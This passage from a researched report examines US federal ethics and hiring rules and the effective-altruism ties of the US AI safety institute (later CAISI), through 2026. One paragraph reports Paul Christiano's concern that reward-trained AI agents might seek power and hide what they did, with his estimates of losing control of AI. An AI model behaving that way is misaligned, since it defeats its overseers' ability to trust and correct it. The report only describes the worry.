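Loyalty to a former employer, which selling shares does not address, comes under a separate regulation on impartiality, 5 CFR 2635.502. It covers matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. Employees should stay out if they have a "covered relationship" with a party and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The concept predates the institute and appears in the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the February 2026 text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covered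 relationships include anyone the employee served in the past year as an officer, trustee, consultant or staff member. They also include a spouse's employer and any organization in which the employee actively participates. Giving money or paying dues does not count as active participation. A federal scientist would therefore have a covered relationship with an effective altruism group if they ran it, but not if they only donated to it.

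| Employee's tie to a party in the matter | Financial-interest statute | Impartiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in it | Applies | Statute governs |
| Works for it or is its trustee now | Applies to its financial interests | Statute governs |
| Left it within the past year | Applies only if a financial interest remains | Applies |
| Left it more than a year ago | Applies only if a financial interest remains | Not on the list |
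| It funded a former employer | Does not apply | Not on the list |
| Shares its outlook | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The list is not complete. In one of the regulation's examples, a Defense Department employee leads tests of a jet engine, and a lifelong friend runs the division that makes it. Friendship isn't on the list, but the employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would question the arrangement.

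Agency ethics officials can authorize an employee to take part anyway if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubts. They may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. They don't have to write the decision down unless the employee asks. The regulation ends with a note that it does not suggest employees should step aside "because of their political, religious, or moral views".

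### Beliefs and associations in hiring

A different body of law, the merit-system statutes, would apply if an agency rejected someone for being an effective altruist. These statutes require agencies to choose career staff for their ability, knowledge and skills, after fair and open competition. They forbid discrimination based on political affiliation or on conduct that doesn't harm anyone's performance at work. They also forbid giving a favored candidate an advantage that no law or rule authorizes, so an official could not rig a search to help an effective altruist either.

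Effective altruism is not a party, and it may not count as a political affiliation under those statutes. The First Amendment protects beliefs and associations more broadly. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that governments generally cannot make public jobs depend on support for a party unless party loyalty is a proper requirement for the work, as in some policymaking posts. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Court ruled that New York could not bar Communist Party members from teaching at its public universities without showing that they intended to further the party's unlawful aims. NIST therefore probably could not lawfully refuse to hire someone for attending effective altruism conferences.

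NIST may still judge how applicants work. It could ask them to design a test of an AI model and estimate the test's error, and turn down those who did it badly. It could also reject someone who refused to test for any danger except an AI takeover. A high estimate of the risk of catastrophe is poor evidence that an applicant would design tests badly or refuse to test for other dangers.

### Grants, contracts and competition

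The rules for research money depend on whether an agency uses a contract or a grant. Agencies use contracts to buy things for their own use and grants to support work with a public purpose. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, but agency staff work with the recipient.

Agencies usually announce a grant competition in a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO). Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, studied 40,514 of these notices from civilian agencies. Each notice has to describe the program, the criteria for judging applications, any restrictions and who may apply. For example, NIST's Point Cloud City program paid for laser-made maps of building interiors. Only state and local governments and their public safety organizations could apply, and NIST gave points for technical merit. Because agency staff choose the subject and write the criteria, an agency keeps a good deal of influence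 even in an open competition.

Federal law encourages competition for grants but doesn't always require it. An agency may skip it if, for instance, Congress has named the recipient or only one organization can do the work, and it normally records its reasons. The law on contracts is stricter. Except for small purchases, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires full and open competition unless one of seven exceptions applies, such as urgent need or the lack of any other capable supplier. Another exception lets agencies maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit or a federally funded research center, which could suit an organization like RAND. The agency has to justify the exception in writing and usually has to publish the justification.

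### Borrowing staff under the IPA

Agencies can also borrow experts under the IPA, the law that Cruz had asked the Commerce Department about. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* lists who may lend them: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Private companies are not on the list. One of a nonprofit's main functions must be providing services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management, and an agency must certify that the nonprofit qualifies. The expert must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days. The loan can last two years, with up to two more if everyone agrees.

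The lender usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it. The Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* advises that whoever benefits most should bear the larger share. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed a sample of agreements at the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and the General Services Administration. These agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the salary, although Energy wanted lenders to cover at least 15 percent. In his July 2024 letter, Senator Cruz described the program as a way to obtain talent "at no cost", which did not fit the usual arrangement at these agencies. The review did not cover the Commerce Department.

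It is normally a crime for an outside organization to pay federal employees for their government work. Cui and colleagues explain that the Office of Government Ethics treats staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as an exception, because Congress specifically provided for shared costs. The other ethics rules still apply. Cusick (2006) told agencies' ethics officials in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that all of the government's standards of conduct covered people on loan. Loaned staff also remain employees of the lender, so the criminal statute on financial conflicts of interest treats the lender's financial interests as their own.

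Agencies have not always managed such ties well. In the 1990s a manager on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of Defense Department procurement, and about $11 million of it went to Livermore. The department sought a waiver only after the manager had started work, and its inspector general said the waiver should have come first.

GAO also found that nobody had a reliable count of these loans. Between the 2016 budget year and June 2019, the Energy Department borrowed 53 people, but the personnel office's database showed only one. The office did not require agencies to report people who came on detail, the kind of loan that all four agencies used. GAO recommended collecting the numbers, but the office refused because it thought this would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program. The agencies generally kept accurate records. They must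 also keep a copy of every agreement, so the Commerce Department should have had any that Cruz requested.

### The Buchanan records

Ben Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the Biden White House is the best-documented staff loan in Open Philanthropy's network. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the government reimbursed Georgetown each month for his salary and benefits. Open Philanthropy funded his research center at Georgetown, but taxpayers paid for his White House work.

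The law would have barred Buchanan from taking part in decisions on, for example, a federal grant to Georgetown. It did not treat Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic as Buchanan's own, because Buchanan didn't work for the company or own the shares. He could therefore help design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and nothing in the published records contradicts him.

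Jason Matheny, who brought Buchanan in, had run the same Georgetown center until he joined the White House in March 2021. Because Georgetown would be a party to any agreement to reimburse it, Matheny may have needed authorization to help arrange one during his first year. The newspaper did not report whether he had authorization or exactly when he acted. Choosing a former colleague was not unusual in itself, since GAO found that agencies most often arranged loans through existing relationships rather than public announcements.

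### An award to RAND without competition

NIST's reported plan to fund RAND did not by itself break competition rules, because those rules apply to awards and no award is known. A contract would have required one of the seven exceptions to open competition, while a grant would have given NIST more freedom. In either case, a NIST official could have committed a crime by helping choose RAND while on loan from it or negotiating for a job there. An official who had left RAND within the past year would have needed authorization to take part.

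Open Philanthropy's gifts would not have disqualified RAND from federal contracts. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, did not break federal ethics rules by serving as an Anthropic trustee, since he had left the government by then. But agencies must also check for organizational conflicts of interest, which are outside interests that could bias a contractor's advice. A contract for RAND to evaluate Anthropic's models would have raised that problem until Matheny gave up the seat in December 2023.

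An award to RAND could have been lawful and still looked like favoritism, especially if NIST's staff had picked RAND because they already knew its researchers. The public record does not show who proposed RAND, whether that person had worked there, whether NIST planned a grant or a contract, or how it would have justified not holding a competition.

### Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mattered more under these rules than his beliefs did. He would have risked a criminal violation if he had kept it while testing the company's models. He gave it up in April 2024, so the impartiality rule became the main concern for the following year. He had technically served the trust, not the company, but the trust helps choose Anthropic's board, so a reasonable person would probably not care about the distinction.

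The institute signed its agreement with Anthropic and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet within that year. Both were probably matters with a specific party, like the jet engine tests in the regulation. Christiano should have stayed out of both unless an ethics official authorized him. Designing general methods for use on any company's models would have been less of a problem. His job at OpenAI had ended in 2021, too long ago to count, so he could work on the o1 tests unless he still had a financial interest in the company.

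An ethics official had good grounds to authorize Christiano to take part, because few people could have replaced him. The decision would still have looked bad to anyone who learned that a recent Anthropic trustee was testing an Anthropic model. No recusal, waiver or authorization for him appears to be public, but this proves little about what happened, since recusals and authorizations often leave no written record.

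Christiano's quick hiring could also have been lawful. According to GAO, agencies routinely used a government-wide authority to hire scientists and engineers directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. A breach would have required more than speed, such as giving Christiano an advantage that no rule allowed. The Commerce Department has not said publicly which hiring authority it used.

### A fellow from a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funds

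Fellows from the Horizon Institute are the most likely case here. The Washington Examiner wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the administration, but the regulation's list of eligible agencies does not include the offices of senators or representatives, which are covered by Congress's own rules.

At an executive agency, an outside salary would be illegal unless the IPA or some other authority covered it. The requirement of 90 days in a career position could be a problem for a nonprofit that hires people mainly to place them in government. A fellow on an IPA loan from Horizon would also have to stay out of any decision on a grant to Horizon, but the rules do not apply the same restriction to Horizon's donors. The fellow could lawfully help write policy on a danger that Open Philanthropy cares about, even if Open Philanthropy's money paid the whole salary.

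Tim Stretton's charge that Horizon's placements create a conflict of interest reasonably describes how donors gain access, but it uses the term more broadly than the law does. Horizon replied that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". That answers a charge that fellows take outside orders, but people can also influence policy through the options they think of and the experts they call.

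One Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department studied how export controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. He worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles those controls, and later received an offer to continue working in government. The personnel office advises agencies not to offer permanent jobs on their own staff to people on loan under the IPA. The newspaper did not report how the bureau had taken him on or what kind of job he was offered, so it is unclear whether that advice applied. No published agreement places a Horizon fellow at the institute.

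### Influence that the rules miss

Critics argue that the rules cover the wrong kinds of ties. Open Philanthropy funded Christiano's center, Buchanan's center, Horizon's training program and research at RAND. An official from any one of these could recommend an award to another without having a covered relationship with it. The rules are also weakest on broad policy, where a shared outlook matters most. An official with no stake in any company can still persuade the government that human extinction deserves more attention than biased hiring software.

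The First Amendment makes this harder to correct because it bars the government from choosing ordinary staff by their beliefs but lets private donors fund people who agree with them. An agency that borrows experts from those donors' grantees may end up with a group that thinks alike, even if it never asks about their beliefs. Competition helps only partly, since staff who share an outlook may also write the criteria.

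The usual reply is that AI safety is a small field and Open Philanthropy was for years one of its few large funders. Christiano's forecasts were fairly ordinary for the field, so a test of people's views strict enough to exclude him would also exclude many of his colleagues. Such a test would also be open to abuse, because an administration could use it to reject people for fearing AI either too much or too little. The government already depends elsewhere on experts with a stake in its decisions. People on loan filled nearly one in eight positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, according to Cui and colleagues, and many came from universities that apply for its grants. The foundation relies on recusal to keep them away from their own employers' applications.

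This is a good argument against excluding people, but it doesn't justify keeping their funding obscure. Cui and colleagues favor the IPA and think attacks on it could leave agencies without the experts they need. They still propose that department heads approve some loans and that agencies publish more about senior ones. A public register of that kind would have shown that Buchanan came from Georgetown, but not that Open Philanthropy paid for most of his center, unless lenders also had to name their donors.

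## What happened to the institute and its EA-linked people after January 2025

The ethics rules allowed most of the institute's ties to effective altruism, but the institute was still vulnerable to a change of president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. By June the institute had lost its director, faced the threat of mass layoffs and been renamed to remove the word "safety". Senator Cruz, who had campaigned against the institute in 2024, now chaired the committee that oversees NIST. Officials gave reasons for these changes other than the ties to effective altruism.

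### The first months under Trump

Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that revoking the order left the institute open, though it removed the instructions behind much of its work. A separate Biden directive on national security still made the institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Trump ordered a review of all such directives, due by 6 March.

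The institute was short of leaders by then. Laurie Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run the private American National Standards Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

The administration was targeting employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Many people in the NIST office that ran the CHIPS Act program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, were also on probation. A rule based on hiring dates applies regardless of an employee's philosophy, although officials may have known which offices it would hurt most.

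The institute's defenders talked mainly about security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be "trivial" and that the country would lose its ability to notice when AI created nuclear or biological risks. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

Layoffs then began elsewhere in the Commerce Department, including in its international trade office and the CHIPS office. Axios reported that technical staff might be spared, which would include the institute's employees. They were still testing advanced models for national security risks, and no company had stopped cooperating. Three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had resisted gutting the agency. Young and Rounds had also cosponsored the 2024 bill to put the institute into law, and the attacks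 on its effective-altruism ties had evidently not changed their minds.

### Lutnick's reasons for the new name

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy, RAND or any member of the institute's staff.

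Lutnick's complaint misdescribed the institute, which had no power to regulate and had published no tests of political speech. It closely resembled Cruz's warning in 2024 that safety testing could lead to censorship. If Cruz's campaign influenced the renaming, the part about censorship is more likely to have done so than the part about donors.

At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick said NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that he wanted to give AI "light-touch" standards like those that had worked for cybersecurity. The new center, CAISI, largely followed that plan. It would write voluntary guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. Lutnick made it "industry's primary point of contact", much as the Biden directive had made the institute the "primary" contact for AI developers. FedScoop described the center's main role as "more or less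 the same".

CAISI's tasks changed to include examining foreign rivals' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. That interpretation fits the center's new diplomatic task better than its testing, most of which continued.

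According to the announcement, CAISI's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could be a criticism of effective altruists, because it seems to exclude forecasts of an AI takeover, and critics of Paul Christiano's appointment had complained about hypothetical risks in similar terms. But the examples include two subjects the institute had tested under Christiano, and Open Philanthropy had funded biosecurity work for years. An administration trying to remove the movement's influence would have had little reason to keep these subjects.

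### Attacks on effective altruism and on Anthropic

No Trump administration official appears to have publicly cited ties to effective altruism as a reason to distrust or change the institute in 2025. The closest statement came from Congress. Christian McMullen, a spokesman for Cruz and the Commerce Committee's Republicans, told Axios early that year that they viewed the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". He was criticizing an idea that many effective altruists share, but he did not mention the movement or its money.

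David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar, often attacked effective altruists, but his targets were donors, advocacy groups and Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Cruz had said much the same about AI companies the year before, when he spoke against the bill on the institute.

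The next month Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI existential risk to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy answered that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its concern about risks and that it supported nonpartisan work (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

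The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's theory because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors paid to study. Sacks was explaining public opinion, and his theory did not involve CAISI.

Sacks came closest to criticizing the institute's own people in a post of 1 March 2026, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of a conservative media watchdog. Agreeing with the investor Marc Andreessen's complaints about Biden's AI policy, he wrote "guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work" once the administration ended, and answered "Anthropic". Those staffers included Kelly and Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on loan from Georgetown. Semafor had reported in 2025 that these hires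 angered people around Trump. But Sacks was complaining about where officials went after the administration, and he mentioned neither the institute nor effective altruism in the post.

The administration's attacks on effective altruism became much louder in September 2026, after several leading figures in AI called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology" he considered "pretty dystopian" lay behind both the movement and calls for AI safety. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected these remarks, none of which was about CAISI.

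Later that month, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". According to Scribner, Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics saw the campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. All this happened more than a year after Lutnick renamed the institute. It shows that officials were willing to denounce the movement by name, which makes their failure to do so in June 2025 more informative.

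### Paul Christiano and the OpenAI board

Christiano, the employee whom critics had most often tied to effective altruism, kept a post at the center after Trump took office. He had joined the institute in April 2024, so if the usual one-year probation applied to him, he was among the easiest people to dismiss in February 2025. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as a technical adviser at CAISI. It is unclear when or why he stopped being head of AI safety. The new title may have been a demotion, since advisers usually have less authority than heads of teams, or he may have wanted to manage less.

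On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added him to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a nonvoting observer there.

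Accounts of his government job also differ. Axios wrote that he "served" as an adviser at CAISI. The South Korean newspaper Financial News reported in *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department, which may be a confused description of the same job. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, the source closest to him, described him in the present tense as a senior adviser at CAISI, so he probably kept the post when he joined the board.

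According to a note at the end of the announcement, Christiano would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Federal law would have required much of this anyway, because he was now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company. Recusing himself from all evaluations also makes sense, because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI.

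It is hard to know whether Christiano's recusal allowed him to work on general testing guidance, because the Commerce Department does not seem to have published its own terms for him. Such guidance is not an evaluation of a model, and the statute usually permits work on broad policy. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so guidance written for them might affect an identifiable class that includes OpenAI. He had also given up designing and running tests, the work he was best known for at the institute.

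Financial News, citing the Financial Times, also reported that Christiano and Amodei had once lived together, when both worked at OpenAI and took part in the effective altruism movement. This matters more for Christiano's earlier work at the institute than for his place on OpenAI's board, because the institute tested an Anthropic model in 2024. If the two men were still close then, an ethics official would have had to consider their friendship as well as Christiano's recent seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

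On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, without mentioning his government post. He argued that AI might soon do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement would produce better automated researchers and make the next one faster. He also worried that AI agents trained by the common method of rewarding high scores might learn to pursue reward by seeking power and hiding what they had done. He did not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimated a 4 percent chance of losing control of AI within a year and 15 percent within three years, and warned again that the numbers did not come from a precise model.

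Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the danger over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The change was smaller than it sounds, since 4 percent is already proportionally closer to 10 than to 1. Still, he cited hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI systems as a reason for more concern. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

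These views were further from the administration's than anything Christiano had published before he joined the institute. Trump was calling fears of a takeover a hoax, while Christiano, who had advised Trump's testing center for more than a year and a half, thought the danger was close. But there is no public sign that the administration pushed him out because of his beliefs. OpenAI listed him as a federal adviser less than a week before the Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism.

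### RAND after the change of president

Open Philanthropy also kept funding RAND. It made two more gifts in 2025, the second in September, the same month Fox News attacked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as a "doomsayer" who might obstruct Trump's AI agenda.

Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* relied mostly on an anonymous former Defense Department official, who said Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" with his view of AI into government and its contractors. Its best evidence was a speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017, while he worked for an intelligence research agency. He said there was "low-hanging fruit" in government "that we should be picking as effective altruists", and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended work at think tanks and contractors.

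The speech is stronger evidence of Matheny's beliefs than the labels Politico's sources used in 2023, because he spoke as a member of the movement and described a strategy. But he was recommending legal jobs to an audience that already shared his interests, six years before the institute existed. The word "infiltrate" was the former official's, and the article contained no example of Matheny placing anyone at the institute.

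RAND rejected the label. Its spokesperson said that Matheny "believes a wide range of views and backgrounds are essential" to good policy analysis and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson added that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that its researchers studied both opportunities and dangers. This is a fair description of an organization as large as RAND, but it doesn't explain why Matheny had once addressed his career advice specifically to effective altruists.

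RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting Biden's executive order, but that its researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This account is consistent with the earlier reports, which attributed the written drafts to Jeff Alstott and his colleagues. It also shifts some of the responsibility to the policymakers.

A RAND spokesperson said that much of its work now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including model evaluations, secure data centers, energy and biosecurity. The spokesperson also said that Matheny accepted that the administration might see AI policy differently and was committed to helping it. RAND was therefore still offering advice, but it is unclear from these statements how much of it officials used. Fox News did not report that any agency had ended a contract with RAND because of Matheny or his donors.

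Criticism of Matheny continued in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published records of how he had brought Buchanan into the Biden White House. Buchanan replied that Trump had also used staff loans to bring AI experts into government. The newspaper's coverage was again about the White House, not the institute.

### The center in 2026

CAISI lost more independence in 2026 than when it was renamed. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article described a fight within the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

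The center also had trouble keeping a director. The administration fired Collin Burns within days of hiring him in April, and *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in July that his successor had left after three months. NIST's head then took on the job temporarily.

In late September Trump officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The State Department also told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

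That month the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. An unnamed White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress test results to please AI companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

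During the same year, the administration's policy moved closer to the one it had inherited. By May, Trump's team was "on the cusp of implementing many of the same policies", according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for more of the "high-quality research conducted by CAISI's informed experts" in a letter copied to Lutnick and the White House chief of staff (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Christiano was still advising the center at the time.

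### Other American agencies and the British institute

Comparing the institute with other offices helps show whether its ties to effective altruism made it a special target. Several American offices with little or no known connection to the movement did worse, and Britain's institute changed its name under a different government.

| Office | What happened | Known connection to effective altruism |
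|---|---|---|
| US institute, then CAISI | Threat of layoffs; new name; testing continued | Christiano; reported plan to fund RAND |
| CHIPS office at NIST | Layoffs | None known |
| Commerce's international trade office | Layoffs | None known |
| Federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Lost a third of its staff | One Horizon fellow from the 2022 class |
| White House biosecurity staff | Cuts to a team of up to 30 | A subject that Open Philanthropy funds |
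| British institute | New name; still well funded | Criticism similar to that in the US |

CISA is a particularly useful comparison because its experts had helped the institute test OpenAI's o1 model. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. One former Horizon fellow is unlikely to explain that. The CHIPS office, like the AI institute, was new and associated with Biden. Neither comparison proves what officials thought about the institute, but both show that an office did not need ties to effective altruism to get into trouble in 2025.

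The cuts to the White House biosecurity staff, which three former officials described anonymously in a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), are a less useful comparison. By August 2026, the White House was trying to strengthen its defenses against biological attacks, partly because officials feared that AI would make pathogens easier to create, the danger RAND had studied in 2023. This makes it harder to read the cuts as hostility to effective altruism's causes in general, although biosecurity is one of the movement's main interests.

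In Britain, critics had also complained about effective altruists' influence on the government's AI safety work. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, and said the institute would no longer work on social issues such as bias and disinformation. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation of AI, and the United States and Britain had refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible development.

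The British government, like the American one, kept security testing and removed "safety" from its institute's name. It also dropped bias and disinformation, which would be a strange way to reduce effective altruists' influence, since the movement's critics on the left wanted governments to emphasize those subjects. A political shift toward security and growth explains both renamings more easily. But the two cases are not fully independent, since Lutnick's department could have copied the British idea.

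CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as the British institute, according to the Associated Press. So ties to effective altruism and a new name did not prevent the British government from funding AI testing.

### Whether the ties made a difference

The claim that the ties caused the institute's treatment has the least support. If it were true, we would expect Christiano to have left early, CAISI to have stopped testing for the dangers he cared about, and offices without such ties to have done better. None of these happened. A defender of the claim could answer that officials hid their motives, or that Christiano's expertise was too valuable to lose. The second answer is plausible, but if officials valued his expertise more than they disliked his associations, the associations were not decisive.

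A more modest claim is that the ties were one argument among several against the institute. This fits Congress in 2024 well, where Cruz raised them alongside complaints about regulation, censorship and foreign influence. It may also fit private conversations in the administration in 2025, when Sacks advised Trump on AI and plainly distrusted the movement's donors. But no public document or named official connects that distrust to the layoffs or the new name, and Lutnick openly gave other reasons.

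The third possibility is that the ties made no difference in the first half of 2025. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, his administration was firing probationary employees across the government, and "safety" had become an unpopular word with Republicans and the British government. An institute of the same age, name and origin would probably have gone through the same events without Christiano or any contact with RAND. This explanation best fits the public evidence, at least for the threatened layoffs and the renaming.

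The ties could still have hurt the institute indirectly by helping to defeat the 2024 bill. If Congress had put the institute's name and mission into law, Lutnick could not have changed them with an announcement. Cruz helped stop the bill, but he would probably have fought it even without the ties. To matter here, the ties would have had to persuade other Republican senators who held out, and none of them has publicly cited the ties as a reason.

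## The removal of Collin Burns and the shift to company ties in 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration dropped CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Burns, an AI researcher, had also worked at OpenAI. His removal is the clearest known case of someone losing a job at the center because of a tie, in this case to a company.

### Two accounts of the removal

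The Commerce Department had chosen Burns to run CAISI. Officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarized by MeriTalk. He was in the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* and a letter from Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which cited the Post (Khanna, 2026).

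The conservative news site The Daily Signal described a change of plan, not a firing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote on 23 April that Commerce had picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason. According to a note at the end of the article, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI.

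Burns could have started work and still been in onboarding, which takes up most people's first four days in a government job. The accounts differ mainly over who made the decision. The Post attributed it to the White House, while The Daily Signal's sources attributed it to Commerce. Both could be right if the White House objected and Commerce then found someone else.

Oddly, the White House had to discover where Burns had worked, even though his LinkedIn profile showed him at Anthropic from December 2024 and whoever chose him at Commerce presumably knew. Goldman reported that unnamed administration officials said nobody had told them about the appointment, so the surprise may have been that Commerce had hired him at all. In 2024, VentureBeat's source had similarly complained that nobody at NIST knew of Paul Christiano's hiring until that day.

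Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, gave only an approximate date for the invitation, about six months before October. The report did not connect the invitation with Burns, though Lutnick may have wanted to avoid another such dispute.

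### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic, Burns's former employer, was in a legal fight with the government when Commerce hired him. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The White House also considered an order to remove Anthropic's products from the whole government.

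But agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency was already using a preview version when Commerce dropped Burns. By early May, Trump was saying that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that he expected to get along with it. A former Anthropic employee might have met less resistance a few weeks later. Relations worsened again in June, when Commerce used export controls against two of the company's models.

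### Whether effective altruism was the objection

No account of Burns's removal cites effective altruism as the reason. The Post reported that he was removed because of his job at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's "hostility toward his former employer". Conservative critics had been attacking effective altruism for years, so Mitchell had good reason to mention it if her sources had raised it. She wrote only that the hire would have been significant because Anthropic was at odds with the administration.

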